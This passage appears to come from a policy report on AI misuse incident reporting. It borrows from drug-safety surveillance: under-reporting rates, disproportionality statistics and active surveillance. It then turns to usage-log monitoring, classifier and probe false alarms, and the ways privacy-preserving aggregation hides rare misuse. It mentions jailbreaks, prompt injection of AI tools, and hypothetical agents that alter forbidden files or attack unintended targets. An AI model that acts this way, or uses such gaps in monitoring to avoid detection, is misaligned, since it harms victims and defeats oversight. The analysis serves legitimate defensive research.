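Too many reports can be as bad as too few. If a service had ten million sessions a day, a filter blocked something in 4% of them, and the law treated every block as a near miss, the developer would file 400,000 reports a day. In 15 days, that would match the roughly 6 million reports that the FDA's old databases received in a year. Most would describe harmless requests. A better rule would require developers to report totals for routine blocks and file individual reports only for serious cases, such as a jailbreak that produced a working exploit.

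Detailed reports can also teach people how to cause harm, since a criminal could use any account of a jailbreak that is precise enough for another company to test. Cybersecurity's practice of fixing a flaw before publishing it works reasonably well when the developer can update its filter. It works badly for open-weight models, because nobody can update the existing copies, and for biology, because a dangerous method remains dangerous after the developer blocks it. In those cases, the receiving agency should get the details and the public should get only totals and conclusions. The drawback is that readers can no longer check the reasoning, as with the METR redactions.

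Governments may have motives besides safety. Officials could use incident reports to favour one company or punish another, and companies could file reports to hurt their rivals. No public evidence shows that the June suspension was political, but the government explained the order too briefly for outsiders to rule that out. As a partial remedy based on the aviation model, one agency could collect and analyse the reports while another decides on restrictions and publishes its reasons. An official who wanted to exaggerate a danger would then have to contradict a separate record.

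### What each source of reports can notice

People inside and outside a company see different parts of the same problem. The table compares six groups that could send reports.

| Who reports | What they are well placed to notice | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harmless requests that the filter blocks; a model that exceeds its instructions | Misuse by other people |
| Security researchers | Jailbreaks and other weaknesses in safeguards | Whether criminals already use them |
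| Partner organisations | How a model behaves on real systems; stolen accounts and dishonest staff | Misuse elsewhere, and sometimes their own lapses |
| Employees of the developer | Internal alerts, weakened rules and warnings that managers ignored | What users did with the model's answers |
| Victims | The harm itself, its timing and its cost | Which model the attacker used, if any |
| Governments | Links between attacks; intelligence about the attackers | Ordinary use, and whatever developers do not share |

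The value of each group's reports depends on what the developer is deciding. A developer that wants to block fewer requests needs reports from researchers as well as complaints from users. One that wants to give more organisations access should ask its existing partners about stolen accounts and misuse by staff. Partners may hesitate to disclose such problems if they expect to lose access, which is a reason to protect those who report promptly.

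Employees are most useful for checking whether the company's public account is complete. An employee might know that managers raised an alert threshold a week before announcing that alerts had fallen. SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. By contrast, Apollo's agreement makes it difficult to publish an employee's remark without OpenAI's confirmation, although Apollo can use it as a lead to find other evidence.

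Victims and security firms can reveal harm that no developer has noticed. CrowdStrike, a security company cited by Williams and Scurrell, reported that in 2025 attackers inserted malicious instructions into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. The developer of the underlying model might have seen only unusual text in a customer's request, while the customer could see what the tool did next.

Investigators will often need several of these reports together. Suppose a thief takes over a bank employee's trusted account, uses it to write an exploit and attacks a hospital. The hospital knows that someone broke in but not how they wrote the code. The bank sees a login at an odd hour. The developer sees a request for an exploit from a customer with permission to make one. If all three report to the same agency, its staff can compare the times and ask the developer to search for the code that the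 hospital recovered. They should first ask the developer to preserve its logs, which may otherwise be deleted before the search is finished.

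## What incident reports leave out

Suppose a developer gave 5,000 more verified users access to a model's cybersecurity abilities six months ago and has since confirmed six reports of misuse. People who judge users by their record could take the low count as a reason to admit more, while those who trust attack tests could reply that the count includes only the cases someone discovered. The disagreement depends on what share of harmful events people report. Medical researchers have measured this many times in their field, but AI developers have not.

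### What the drug and vaccine databases collect

The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) was the main US drug database until the agency's new monitoring system replaced it in March 2026. According to the FDA, FAERS holds reports of adverse events, medication errors and quality complaints that led to an adverse event. The new system's public dashboard opened with about 32.8 million reports. Companies' reporting duties stayed the same, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), but the FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

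The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) does the same job for vaccines. The FDA runs it with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and health workers, manufacturers and the public can submit reports. Britain's Yellow Card scheme covers medicines, vaccines, medical devices, counterfeit products and e-cigarettes.

None of these systems requires proof. *The Yellow Card scheme*, guidance from the British regulator MHRA, says a suspicion is enough. VAERS encourages vaccine providers to report every adverse event after a vaccination, whether or not they blame the vaccine. This is sensible because a doctor who sees one case cannot tell whether it belongs to a pattern, but it means the reports also include coincidences. Babies receive many vaccines between two and six months of age, when their risk of high fevers, seizures and sudden infant death is also greatest. If one baby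 in 10,000 had a seizure in any given week, and a million babies received a harmless vaccine, about 100 of them would have a seizure in the following week.

Reports of AI misuse may not show whether the harm would have happened without the model. A criminal who asked Claude to polish a fraudulent email might have sent much the same email without it. The report would show that the criminal used Claude, but not that Claude made the fraud possible. A developer that counts every such case as harm caused by the model is more likely to keep restrictions that achieve little.

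### Where AI incident counts come from

The AI Incident Database, a public, non-governmental collection, supplied the AI Index's incident count for 2024. Gailmard and colleagues list it as voluntary, with no formal protections for people who report. Most of its entries are based on news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the world's news, but warns that these are probably only a subset of all incidents.

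Developers also publish threat reports about misuse they have found. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic discovered the campaign in its own traffic and acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, so it would not have seen any work the group did with other models. Threat reports also describe selected cases, and readers cannot tell from them how many others the company found or missed.

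### Under-reporting

Doctors have no reason to report a drug unless they suspect it of causing harm, and even then they may not bother. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to what health professionals know and believe about reporting.

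The standard estimate of under-reporting comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In these studies, researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Six reports would therefore represent about 100 events at the median rate, 33 at 82% and 300 at 98%.

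Serious drug reactions were not consistently reported more often. In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions. Studies that looked for one particular serious reaction to one drug found a median of 85%.

*The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) uses a method that AI researchers could copy. It divides the rate of reports to VAERS by the rate of the same illness in separate health records covering about 9 million people. After the 2012–13 flu vaccine, VAERS received 0.59 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, per million doses. The health records showed 4.94 cases per million, so about 12% of cases were reported to VAERS. The table compares some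 of the paper's results, and older ones it cites, with figures from *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

| Event | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | Under 1% |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in Canada | 4% of 674 cases |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2012–13 flu vaccine | 12% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2009 swine flu vaccine, civilian men aged 17–44 | 15% |
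| The same, men in the US military | 55% |
| Polio caused by the oral polio vaccine | 68% |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | 72% of 81 cases |
| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after the 2009 swine flu vaccine | 76% |

Some of these figures are uncertain, such as the military one, which rests on five reports. But the spread is too wide to be chance. Part of it arose because health authorities promoted reporting heavily during the 2009 pandemic and the armed forces had their own policy on reporting to VAERS. Organisations that make reporting part of the job seem to receive more reports.

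Misuse of AI is probably harder to notice than a drug reaction. A patient usually knows which tablets they took, but the victim of a cyberattack rarely learns whether the attacker used a model, let alone which one, and the attacker has no reason to say. For a victim's report to reach the developer, someone must detect the attack, recognise that AI played a part, identify the model and pass on what they know. If, to take invented numbers, the chances of these steps were 50%, 20%, 25% and 40%, the developer would hear about only 1% of attacks. Even with fairly generous numbers, it would hear about only a small share.

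A developer can find cases of misuse in its own logs without reports from victims, as Anthropic did in 2025, but the number it finds depends on how hard it looks. A company that must disclose confirmed misuse and expects bad publicity from doing so has a reason to keep its monitoring team small. A rival that hires more investigators will report more misuse and look more dangerous.

These omissions make a model look safer than it is, which encourages developers to widen access too far. The error can also grow when access widens. If the 5,000 new users include many companies with zero data retention, the developer will detect a smaller share of misuse than before, and its count of incidents could fall while actual misuse rises.

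### Publicity and warnings

In 2007 the inactive ingredients changed in Eltroxin, New Zealand's only funded thyroid hormone tablet. There had been 14 adverse-event reports about the old tablets in 30 years, and there were more than 1,400 about the new ones in 18 months, although independent tests found the same amount of the active ingredient and equivalent absorption. Reports were more common where local papers covered the story heavily. Three regions with heavy coverage had 22% of the population and 41% of the reports, while Auckland, where coverage was not heavy, had 31% of the population and 16% of the reports. People in the three regions were thus about 3.6 times as likely to report as people in Auckland.

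New Zealand had a similar episode with the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found that reports rose from an average of 6 a month before any coverage to 79 a month while television stories ran. In France, a reformulated thyroid drug accounted for most of the roughly 32,000 adverse effects that patients reported in 2017, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*.

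An official warning seems to increase reporting less than a television story does. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined drugs that had been the subject of an FDA alert. For the 43 drugs where it was possible, the study also used a sham date five quarters earlier, when nothing had happened. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham dates, and they rose by half or more after seven of each. The comparison is imperfect because the sham dates fell earlier in each drug's life, when growing sales may have been increasing reports anyway. Still, after 16 other FDA safety communications from 2010 to 2015, reports of the named side effect showed no consistent rise or fall, though a few increased greatly.

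It would be a mistake to dismiss reports because publicity prompted them. *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* (Dew, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) argues that New Zealand's media drew out reactions that patients would normally have kept to themselves. This is plausible, since 94% of reactions went unreported in the median study. Events in Israel show how dismissing reports can harm patients. According to *A natural experiment in mass media modulated pharmacokinetics*, Eltroxin's manufacturer blamed the New Zealand reports mainly on the media and did not mention them when it registered the new tablets with Israel's health ministry in 2008. When the tablets reached Israeli patients in 2011, some developed symptoms of too much or too little thyroid hormone. Their doctors did not connect the symptoms to the new formula because they did not know it had changed.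 *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* concludes that the missing information had kept the ministry from acting in advance.

Publicity affects which AI model gets blamed. Claude and ChatGPT are well known, so a journalist who hears that a thief "used AI" will probably ask about them first. Incident databases amplify this bias because they rely heavily on news reports. The AI Index's count of incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, which could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporters covering it. Publicity therefore adds pressure for tighter restrictions on famous models, while misuse of an obscure open-weight model may never be reported. A developer that compares its record with a less famous rival's will probably look worse even if the two are equally safe.

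Unannounced changes have the opposite effect. If a developer loosens a filter without announcing it, a security team that sees a new kind of attack a week later is in the same position as the Israeli doctors, because it doesn't know the filter has changed.

### The first months after release

Many writers on drug safety assume that reports climb for two years after approval and then drop, a pattern called the Weber effect. J.C.P. Weber described it in 1984 for a group of anti-inflammatory painkillers in Britain. He found that the drop came from mild reactions, while reports of serious ones held steady. Under British rules at the time, doctors were supposed to watch new drugs especially closely for their first two years, which may have helped create the pattern. The Yellow Card scheme still asks for reports of all suspected reactions to products under additional monitoring, but only serious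 ones for established medicines.

Later studies mostly did not find the pattern. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) counted 334,984 reports on 62 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about nine months and then levelled off. Only six of the 42 drugs with records long enough to test for a later decline showed a significant one. The paper had no figures for how many people took each drug, but it cites an FDA study that adjusted for use and reached the same conclusion. Four of its five authors worked for AdverseEvents, a company that analysed FAERS data and so had an interest in finding it reliable. More recently, *Diverging Safety Signals* looked at three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and found the early peak in one.

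For AI, the levelling-off matters more than the disputed peak. If reports on a new drug take about nine months to reach their normal level, we should expect a low count in the first few months whether or not the drug is safe. Victims and investigators may need just as long to connect an attack with an AI model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and had replaced it twice by November. By the time an attack is connected with a model, the developer may have widened access to the model's successor because there were few early reports.

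Jailbreak reports may peak early because researchers rush to attack a new model, as the Amazon team did within three days of Fable 5's release, and then move on to the next one. If reports fall in the third month, the safeguards may have improved or the researchers may have lost interest. A developer can tell which by paying a fixed number of testers to keep attacking the model. Without that check, both the slow start and the later fall in reports make it more likely that the developer will widen access too soon.

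### Duplicate and incomplete reports

A patient, a hospital and a manufacturer may all report the same drug reaction. The FDA warns that its database contains many duplicates, that some reports lack necessary information, and that nobody has verified what they contain. Public counts can also jump when rules change. Until May 2025, the public VAERS files included only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. Adding follow-up reports then made the files grow without any new events. Europe's drug database grew after a legal change took effect in 2012, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes this mainly to reports of non-serious reactions from people who aren't health professionals.

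Duplicate reports also inflate counts of AI incidents, since 40 newspapers may describe one attack. The AI Incident Database groups such reports under a single incident, but this can hide an incident's scale. The 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations might count as one incident, the same as a chatbot that insulted a customer. Grouping can therefore make wider access look safer than it is, just as duplicates can make it look more dangerous, so a database should give the number of victims as well as the number of incidents.

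Missing details do more damage. A developer who reads that an attacker "used Claude" in the summer of 2026 can't tell whether the attacker used Fable 5 or an older model, or whether the attack came before or after the July classifier. The developer needs to know both to decide whether to loosen the current filter. These gaps don't favour either side of the decision, but they make it harder to compare incidents before and after a change, and a developer may mistake an unclear comparison for evidence that the change did no harm.

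### The missing denominator

According to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, the FDA's new dashboard opens with a notice that its data alone cannot establish how often an event occurs, whether it is becoming more common, or which of two products causes it more often. The same twenty reports that would be alarming among 1,000 users of a drug would be reassuring among ten million.

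AI developers can fill this gap from their usage logs, but they still have to choose what to divide by. Suppose confirmed misuse rises from five cases to ten while the number of users rises from one million to four million. The rate per user has halved, which suggests the new users are no more dangerous than the old ones, but the public now faces twice as many cases of misuse. A developer should use the rate to judge whether its vetting still works and the count to judge whether the total harm is tolerable.

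Dividing incidents by all sessions can also make a model look safer than it is. Ten incidents in a billion sessions looks negligible, but nearly all those sessions were requests for recipes, homework or ordinary code. A better denominator for a gated capability is the number of sessions that used it. Outsiders face a worse problem because incident databases don't include usage figures, and a raw count makes a popular model look dangerous.

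### What reports do well

Regulators keep collecting reports despite these faults because reports catch harms that trials miss. In July 2021, VAERS data indicated that people reported Guillain-Barré syndrome more often after Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine than after Pfizer's or Moderna's. The FDA added a warning to the Janssen vaccine, and in December a federal advisory committee recommended the other two over it, partly because of this finding (Hanson et al., 2022). Reports also gave the first warning about an early rotavirus vaccine.

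Reports work best when the harm is striking, rare among people who have not used the product, and occurs soon after use. Under-reporting matters less in such cases because even a small fraction of the true number stands out when almost no cases would otherwise be expected. Some AI incidents fit this description. If a penetration tester's AI agent attacks a hospital that was never part of the job, the tester will notice, and few other causes could explain it. A rise in ordinary fraud does not fit, because fraud is common and has many causes.

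A jailbreak report with a full transcript is stronger evidence than any report in FAERS because the developer can reproduce the failure. Within minutes, the developer can run the jailbreak again, try it on harder targets and see whether it works on other models. A doctor who reports kidney failure after a drug cannot repeat it in the same patient under the same conditions. People could therefore take the Amazon bypass seriously without first estimating a reporting rate.

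Incident reports are much better evidence for tightening a restriction than for loosening one. One reproducible report can prove that a safeguard can be bypassed. Six confirmed cases of misuse show that misuse happened at least six times, but they put no upper limit on the total.

### Measuring what goes unreported

To find that upper limit, a developer has to measure how much misuse it misses. If it detects 80% of misuse, six detected cases imply a true total of seven or eight, and supporters of wider access have a good argument. If it detects 5%, the same six cases imply a total of about 120.

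Planting cases is the most direct way to test what share of misuse the monitoring staff catch. Unannounced attacks by hired testers can do this while also measuring how quickly the staff respond. Suppose an outside evaluator has testers plant 50 realistic cases in approved accounts, and the staff catch ten. The detection rate is then about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11% to 33%. If the staff also caught six real cases, that range would suggest a total between 18 and 55. This assumes that criminals are as easy to catch as the testers. The most careful ones probably aren't, so the true total could be higher. Evaluators could also test what victims notice by using a model to break into a company, with its directors' consent, and seeing whether its security team works out that AI was involved and tells anyone.

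The other test, which Miller and colleagues ran for vaccines, compares the reports with a source that does not depend on them. Insurers investigate cyberattack claims, and police sometimes seize a suspect's computer, which may show which model the suspect used. An investigator could give the developer 40 attacks known from such sources to have involved its model and ask how many it had already flagged. If it had flagged ten, it catches about a quarter. If it flagged 50 attacks in all over the same period, the true number is about 50 ÷ 0.25, or 200, of which only 80 appear in either source. This is the capture-recapture method, which biologists use to count fish. Researchers applied it to VAERS in 2001, in the rotavirus case, and estimated that 47% of cases had been reported to the system.

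The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to be on the other. Large, conspicuous attacks are likely to appear on both, which makes the overlap too big and the estimated total too small. Insurance records also leave out victims without cover, and police records leave out criminals clever enough to avoid arrest. The estimate is therefore better treated as a minimum than as a best guess, but a developer would still learn more from it than from six reports.

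Timing is the main practical obstacle. An insurer may take months to settle a claim, and police may take longer to examine a computer, while Anthropic normally deletes its logs after 30 days. The developer could keep a short record of every flagged conversation, with the date, the account and the type of request, and later compare these records with the outside cases. The comparison would show which attacks it had caught. To learn why it missed the others, it would also need to keep a sample of the conversations it had not flagged.

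## Finding warning signs in reports and usage logs

A developer that gives 5,000 more security professionals access to a model needs to know quickly if some of them misuse it. Supporters of gradual access expect reports and usage logs to reveal misuse in time for the developer to restrict access again, but people who rely on attack tests doubt the warning would come before the damage. Drug regulators have long used statistics to search reports for warning signs, and AI developers can also search their usage logs.

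### Comparing shares of reports

Regulators often don't know how many people take a drug, so they compare what the reports are about. If 6% of reports on one drug mention liver failure, against 1% of reports on all other drugs, that drug deserves a closer look. Statisticians call this disproportionality analysis.

An AI developer could do the same with access tiers. In an invented example, a developer receives 200 reports about a new tier in six months, 12 of them alleging that someone used the model to break into a computer system. Over the same period, it receives 4,000 reports about its other tiers, 40 of them about break-ins.

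| | Break-ins | All other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tier | 12 (a) | 188 (b) | 200 |
| Other tiers | 40 (c) | 3,960 (d) | 4,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 6% ÷ 1% = 6

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (12 ÷ 188) ÷ (40 ÷ 3,960) ≈ 6.3

The two ratios are close when the harm makes up a small part of the reports. Twelve cases leave a lot of uncertainty, so the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from about 3.3 to 12.2. Some researchers count a result as a signal only if there are at least three reports and the whole interval lies above 1. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination* used this rule to study a pair of cancer drugs.

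A chi-squared test measures how far the table departs from an even spread. The new tier received 200 of the 4,200 reports, so with an even spread it would have had about 2.5 of the 52 break-in reports. It had 12, which gives a chi-squared of about 35 after the usual correction for small counts. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed a screen that regulators still use in various forms. It requires at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4, and the new tier easily meets all three criteria. Chance alone produces a chi-squared of 4 or more in roughly one comparison in 20, so a developer that checks hundreds of combinations of tier and harm should expect some false alarms.

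A third measure, the information component (IC), compares the observed number of reports with the expected number on a scale where each extra point means a doubling. *Molecular basis of mood and cognitive adverse events* describes a version that adds 0.5 to the observed count, and the standard formula does the same to the expected count:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

For the new tier the result is about 2.1, or slightly more than four times the expected number.

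The added halves matter most when there are few reports. Suppose a developer receives one report of sabotage where it expected 0.02. The plain ratio is 50, but the single report could be a mistake. With the halves added, the ratio falls to about 2.9. If the developer had received 100 reports where it expected two, the plain ratio would also be 50, but the adjusted ratio would still be 40. Statisticians say that Bayesian methods "shrink" small counts in this way. The calculation starts by assuming that the new tier is like the others and moves away from that assumption only as reports accumulate. According to *PDL1 inhibitors may be associated with a lower risk of allograft rejection*, the information component carries less risk of false signals than other measures. But a real danger with only one report also gets a modest score, so someone should read every report of a very serious harm,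 whatever its score.

### Other causes of a high ratio

Publicity alone could produce the table above. Suppose break-ins are no more common in the new tier than elsewhere, and the developer has received 190 reports about the new tier. Two of them, or about 1%, concern break-ins, the same share as in the other tiers. A newspaper then runs a story about a break-in by someone in the new tier, and people become six times as likely to report break-ins there. The two reports become 12, the total rises from 190 to 200, and the PRR rises from about 1 to 6. A sixfold increase is plausible, since reports on the antidepressant venlafaxine rose about thirteenfold during television coverage in New Zealand.

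Dates can help the developer tell the difference. If most of the 12 reports arrived after the story but describe break-ins that happened before it, the story probably prompted people to report them. The developer should still investigate the break-ins, since they may be real, but the ratio would no longer be evidence that the new tier is worse than the others.

Fewer blocks can also raise the PRR, because users of a trusted tier have less reason to complain about refusals, so break-ins make up a larger share of their reports. Suppose 3,400 of the 4,000 reports about the other tiers are complaints about blocked requests, while the new tier has only 20 such complaints. Excluding these complaints, break-ins account for 12 of 180 reports in the new tier and 40 of 600 elsewhere. Both shares are 6.7%, so the PRR is 1, and the warning sign appeared only because the new tier had fewer complaints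 about blocked requests.

Unrelated complaints can hide a real problem in the same way. If a billing error led to 2,000 extra reports about the new tier, the share of its reports that involve break-ins would fall from 6% to about 0.5%, and the PRR would drop below 1, even though there were just as many break-ins.

A better comparison group removes some of these distortions. Antibody drugs are well known to cause severe allergic reactions, so *A risk of serious anaphylatic reactions to asthma biologics* compared asthma antibodies with other antibodies as well as with all drugs. An AI developer could likewise compare a new security tier with an older one whose users do similar work and run into few blocks.

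### How the screens perform for drugs

Evans and his co-authors tried their screen on the 15 new drugs with the most reports in Britain's Yellow Card data from 1996 to 1998. It produced 481 signals. About 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating, and 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further investigation. The many known reactions are evidence that the screen detects real harms. The percentages do not show how many known reactions the screen missed, or how many of the 80 signals turned out to be real.

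The main advantage of disproportionality methods is speed. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* reports that they can detect problems years earlier than traditional manual review. It also notes that continuous screening of the European database produces many statistical signals that staff have to check by hand.

Changing the formula does little to reduce this work. A European research project called PROTECT found that the choice of formula mattered little and could be based on ease of use, according to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*. The threshold mattered more, because it determines how early signals appear, how many there are and how many staff are needed to check them. A threshold that catches more real harms usually lets through more false alarms. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*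 adds that the share of signals that are real tends to fall as a drug gets older, partly because its reports become more numerous and varied.

AI developers have the opposite problem, since they often replace a model before many reports about it have arrived. Even the minimum of three reports may come too late. If 94% of events went unreported, as in the median study of drug reactions, three reports would correspond to about 50 events. A developer could wait that long to detect a minor harm, such as an AI agent changing files it was told to leave alone, but not to detect attacks on hospitals. Statistical screening of reports is therefore most useful for harms that are fairly common and do limited damage each time.

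### Searching the records of everyone exposed

In active surveillance, investigators search the records of everyone who used a product instead of waiting for reports. In 2007, the US Congress required the FDA to set up such a system, which became Sentinel. By April 2024, Sentinel's main database covered more than 1.3 billion person-years, and 128.7 million people were still enrolled and adding new data, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025).

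Insurers and health organisations keep their own data and convert them to a common format, so the FDA does not collect all these records in one place. The operations centre sends each organisation the same program to run on its own records, and each returns only summary results. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* lists longer follow-up and a denominator for calculating rates as the main advantages over spontaneous reports.

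Evidence of a possible harm can become stronger or weaker once investigators know how many people were exposed and how often the harm occurred among them. The FDA found one published case of severe low blood sugar in a baby who was taking a beta-blocker for a growth of blood vessels. It then used its Sentinel system to study how children use these drugs and how often those children have low blood sugar. The results and other evidence led to a warning on the labels of all beta-blockers. In another case, a small sample from a registry suggested that babies had more heart defects if their mothers took the wakefulness drugs modafinil or armodafinil, but two Sentinel analyses found no association.

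Sentinel can also search for harms that nobody has suspected. A program called TreeScan sorts diagnoses into a tree and looks for branches with more cases than expected. The FDA tried it on three drugs in 2022, choosing only drugs with at least 25,000 new users. For semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, the alerts included nausea, a known side effect, and obesity, which many of the patients already had. For the migraine drug erenumab, one alert was for disease of the brain's blood vessels, but staff who examined the patients' histories found little reason to suspect the drug.

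Signal searches are now routine and had covered eight products by December 2025, according to the minutes in FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). By the end of 2024, two had led to formal investigations, and the FDA closed both at the first stage. Until then, Sentinel had been more useful for testing suspicions than for raising new ones.

The FDA also cannot use Sentinel to answer many of its questions. Between 2016 and 2021, the agency judged its main analysis system insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns, often because the data lacked clinical detail, according to slides from the Sentinel System (2024). An insurance claim may show that a patient had a scan but not what the scan found. Maro, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Six Years of FDA's Postmarket Active Risk Identification and Analysis System (ARIA)* that the FDA evaluated 133 concerns over those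 years and had closed 54 with a regulatory decision. Better statistics may not solve the problem. *Methods for drug safety signal detection* (2022) reviewed ways of finding signals in routine health data and found none that was best across all drugs and outcomes.

### What usage logs add

An AI developer's logs can provide a denominator much faster than health records can. In the invented example, suppose the logs show 1.2 million cybersecurity requests in the new tier and 4 million in the others. The 12 and 40 reported break-ins then both equal ten per million requests, and the apparent sixfold difference disappears. If the new tier had made only 200,000 requests, its rate would be 60 per million, and the difference would remain.

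Sentinel links prescriptions to what happened to patients afterwards. AI logs mostly record requests that could lead to harm, so the developer needs reports from victims or security firms to learn about the harm itself. AI agents are a partial exception, because an agent that carries out an attack may record its steps in the log.

Sentinel's design could help investigate attacks in which someone used several developers' models. After hackers break into a hospital's network, an agency could send Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies the same search, asking how many accounts had requested help in the previous month with the flaw the hackers used. Each company would search its own logs and return a number, without having to hand over conversations. Investigators could use a high total to decide where to look next, but they would need the underlying records to identify a suspect.

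### Studying logs while protecting privacy

Most conversations with an AI model are private and harmless, so developers have built tools that summarise many of them without showing staff each one. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how Anthropic's tool, Clio, does this. One language model extracts what each user asked for, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar conversations and discards groups that are too small, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. Another model summarises each remaining group, and a final one scores how well the summary protects privacy, from 1 to 5. *Clio* (2024) reports that Anthropic used the tool to analyse millions of conversations and found coordinated misuse, including automated spam produced through multiple accounts.

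Clio relies on language models to remove private details, but *CLIOPATRA* shows that some can still leak. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Its system uses differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness so that the published results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. An outsider who sees the results can therefore learn very little about that person.

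Google has since used Urania on real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana tool to create or edit images. According to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google's researchers could study overall trends but could not view individual images or conversations. The privacy guarantee did not necessarily make the summaries worse. In an earlier evaluation, language models used as judges rated some of Urania's summaries higher than those from a version without the guarantee.

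The features that protect users' privacy also hide rare misuse. If 20 people ask for help with the same kind of attack, a rule that discards groups of fewer than 50 removes them from the results. Differential privacy hides even more, because adding any one person, including an attacker, barely changes the result. Analysis with these protections can still show a developer what most users of a new tier are doing, whether that has changed, and whether someone is running a large spam operation. The developer needs separate software that examines each request in order to catch a single dangerous user.

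### Rare misuse among millions of requests

Suppose a model receives 100 million requests in a month and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It catches 99 dangerous requests and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms here because harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one.

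The developer can add a second review that keeps 90% of the real alarms and 0.1% of the false ones:

| | Dangerous requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first classifier | 99 | About 100,000 | 0.1% |
| After the second review | About 89 | About 100 | 47% |

A small team could investigate the remaining 189 alarms, but the system now misses about 11 of the 100 dangerous requests instead of one.

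The second review also makes it possible to notice a rise in dangerous requests. If these doubled to 200 after the developer widened access, flags from the first classifier would rise by only 0.1%, from 100,099 to 100,198, and ordinary changes in traffic would hide the increase. The number still flagged after the second review would rise by almost half, from 189 to about 278. A developer that cites a steady number of classifier flags as evidence that wider access is safe should therefore say which stage it counted.

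The 47% figure is right only if the two stages make independent errors, so that the second stage is no more likely to flag a harmless request that the first stage flagged than any other harmless request. This is probably too optimistic, because the false alarms will include many requests from penetration testers and malware analysts, which look dangerous to almost any reviewer. If the second review kept 1% of the false alarms instead of 0.1%, about 1,000 would remain, and only 8% of the final alarms would be real. If it kept 10%, fewer than 1% of the final alarms would be real.

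Experiments give some support for using two different kinds of reviewer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined a probe, which reads a model's internal activity, with language models that read the text. The combination did better than either part alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. This suggests that the two make different mistakes, though not necessarily independent ones, so the second reviewer adds information.

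Google uses probes to detect cyber misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. The language model reviewed about 8% of requests, and the combined system made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margin was uncertain. One version cost about a fiftieth as much as having the language model check everything.

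Published error rates are still far from those in the example. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe they built for a model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages when they set it to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. If the probe wrongly flagged 5% of 100 million requests, it would raise five million false alarms. The harmless conversations in the test were deliberately difficult, so the false alarm rate in ordinary traffic would probably be much lower, but it would need to be 50 times lower to match the example.

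Some false alarms come from poor training data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes that detect hidden instructions in the material an AI agent reads. A standard probe flagged 98% of harmless text that resembled an attack, while a new probe trained on matched harmless examples flagged 11%. At the default setting, the standard probe sent 315,000 of every million items to a second check, and the new one sent 74,000. At one second per check, these would take about 88 hours and 21 hours. The probes were tested on applications included in their training, and they may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

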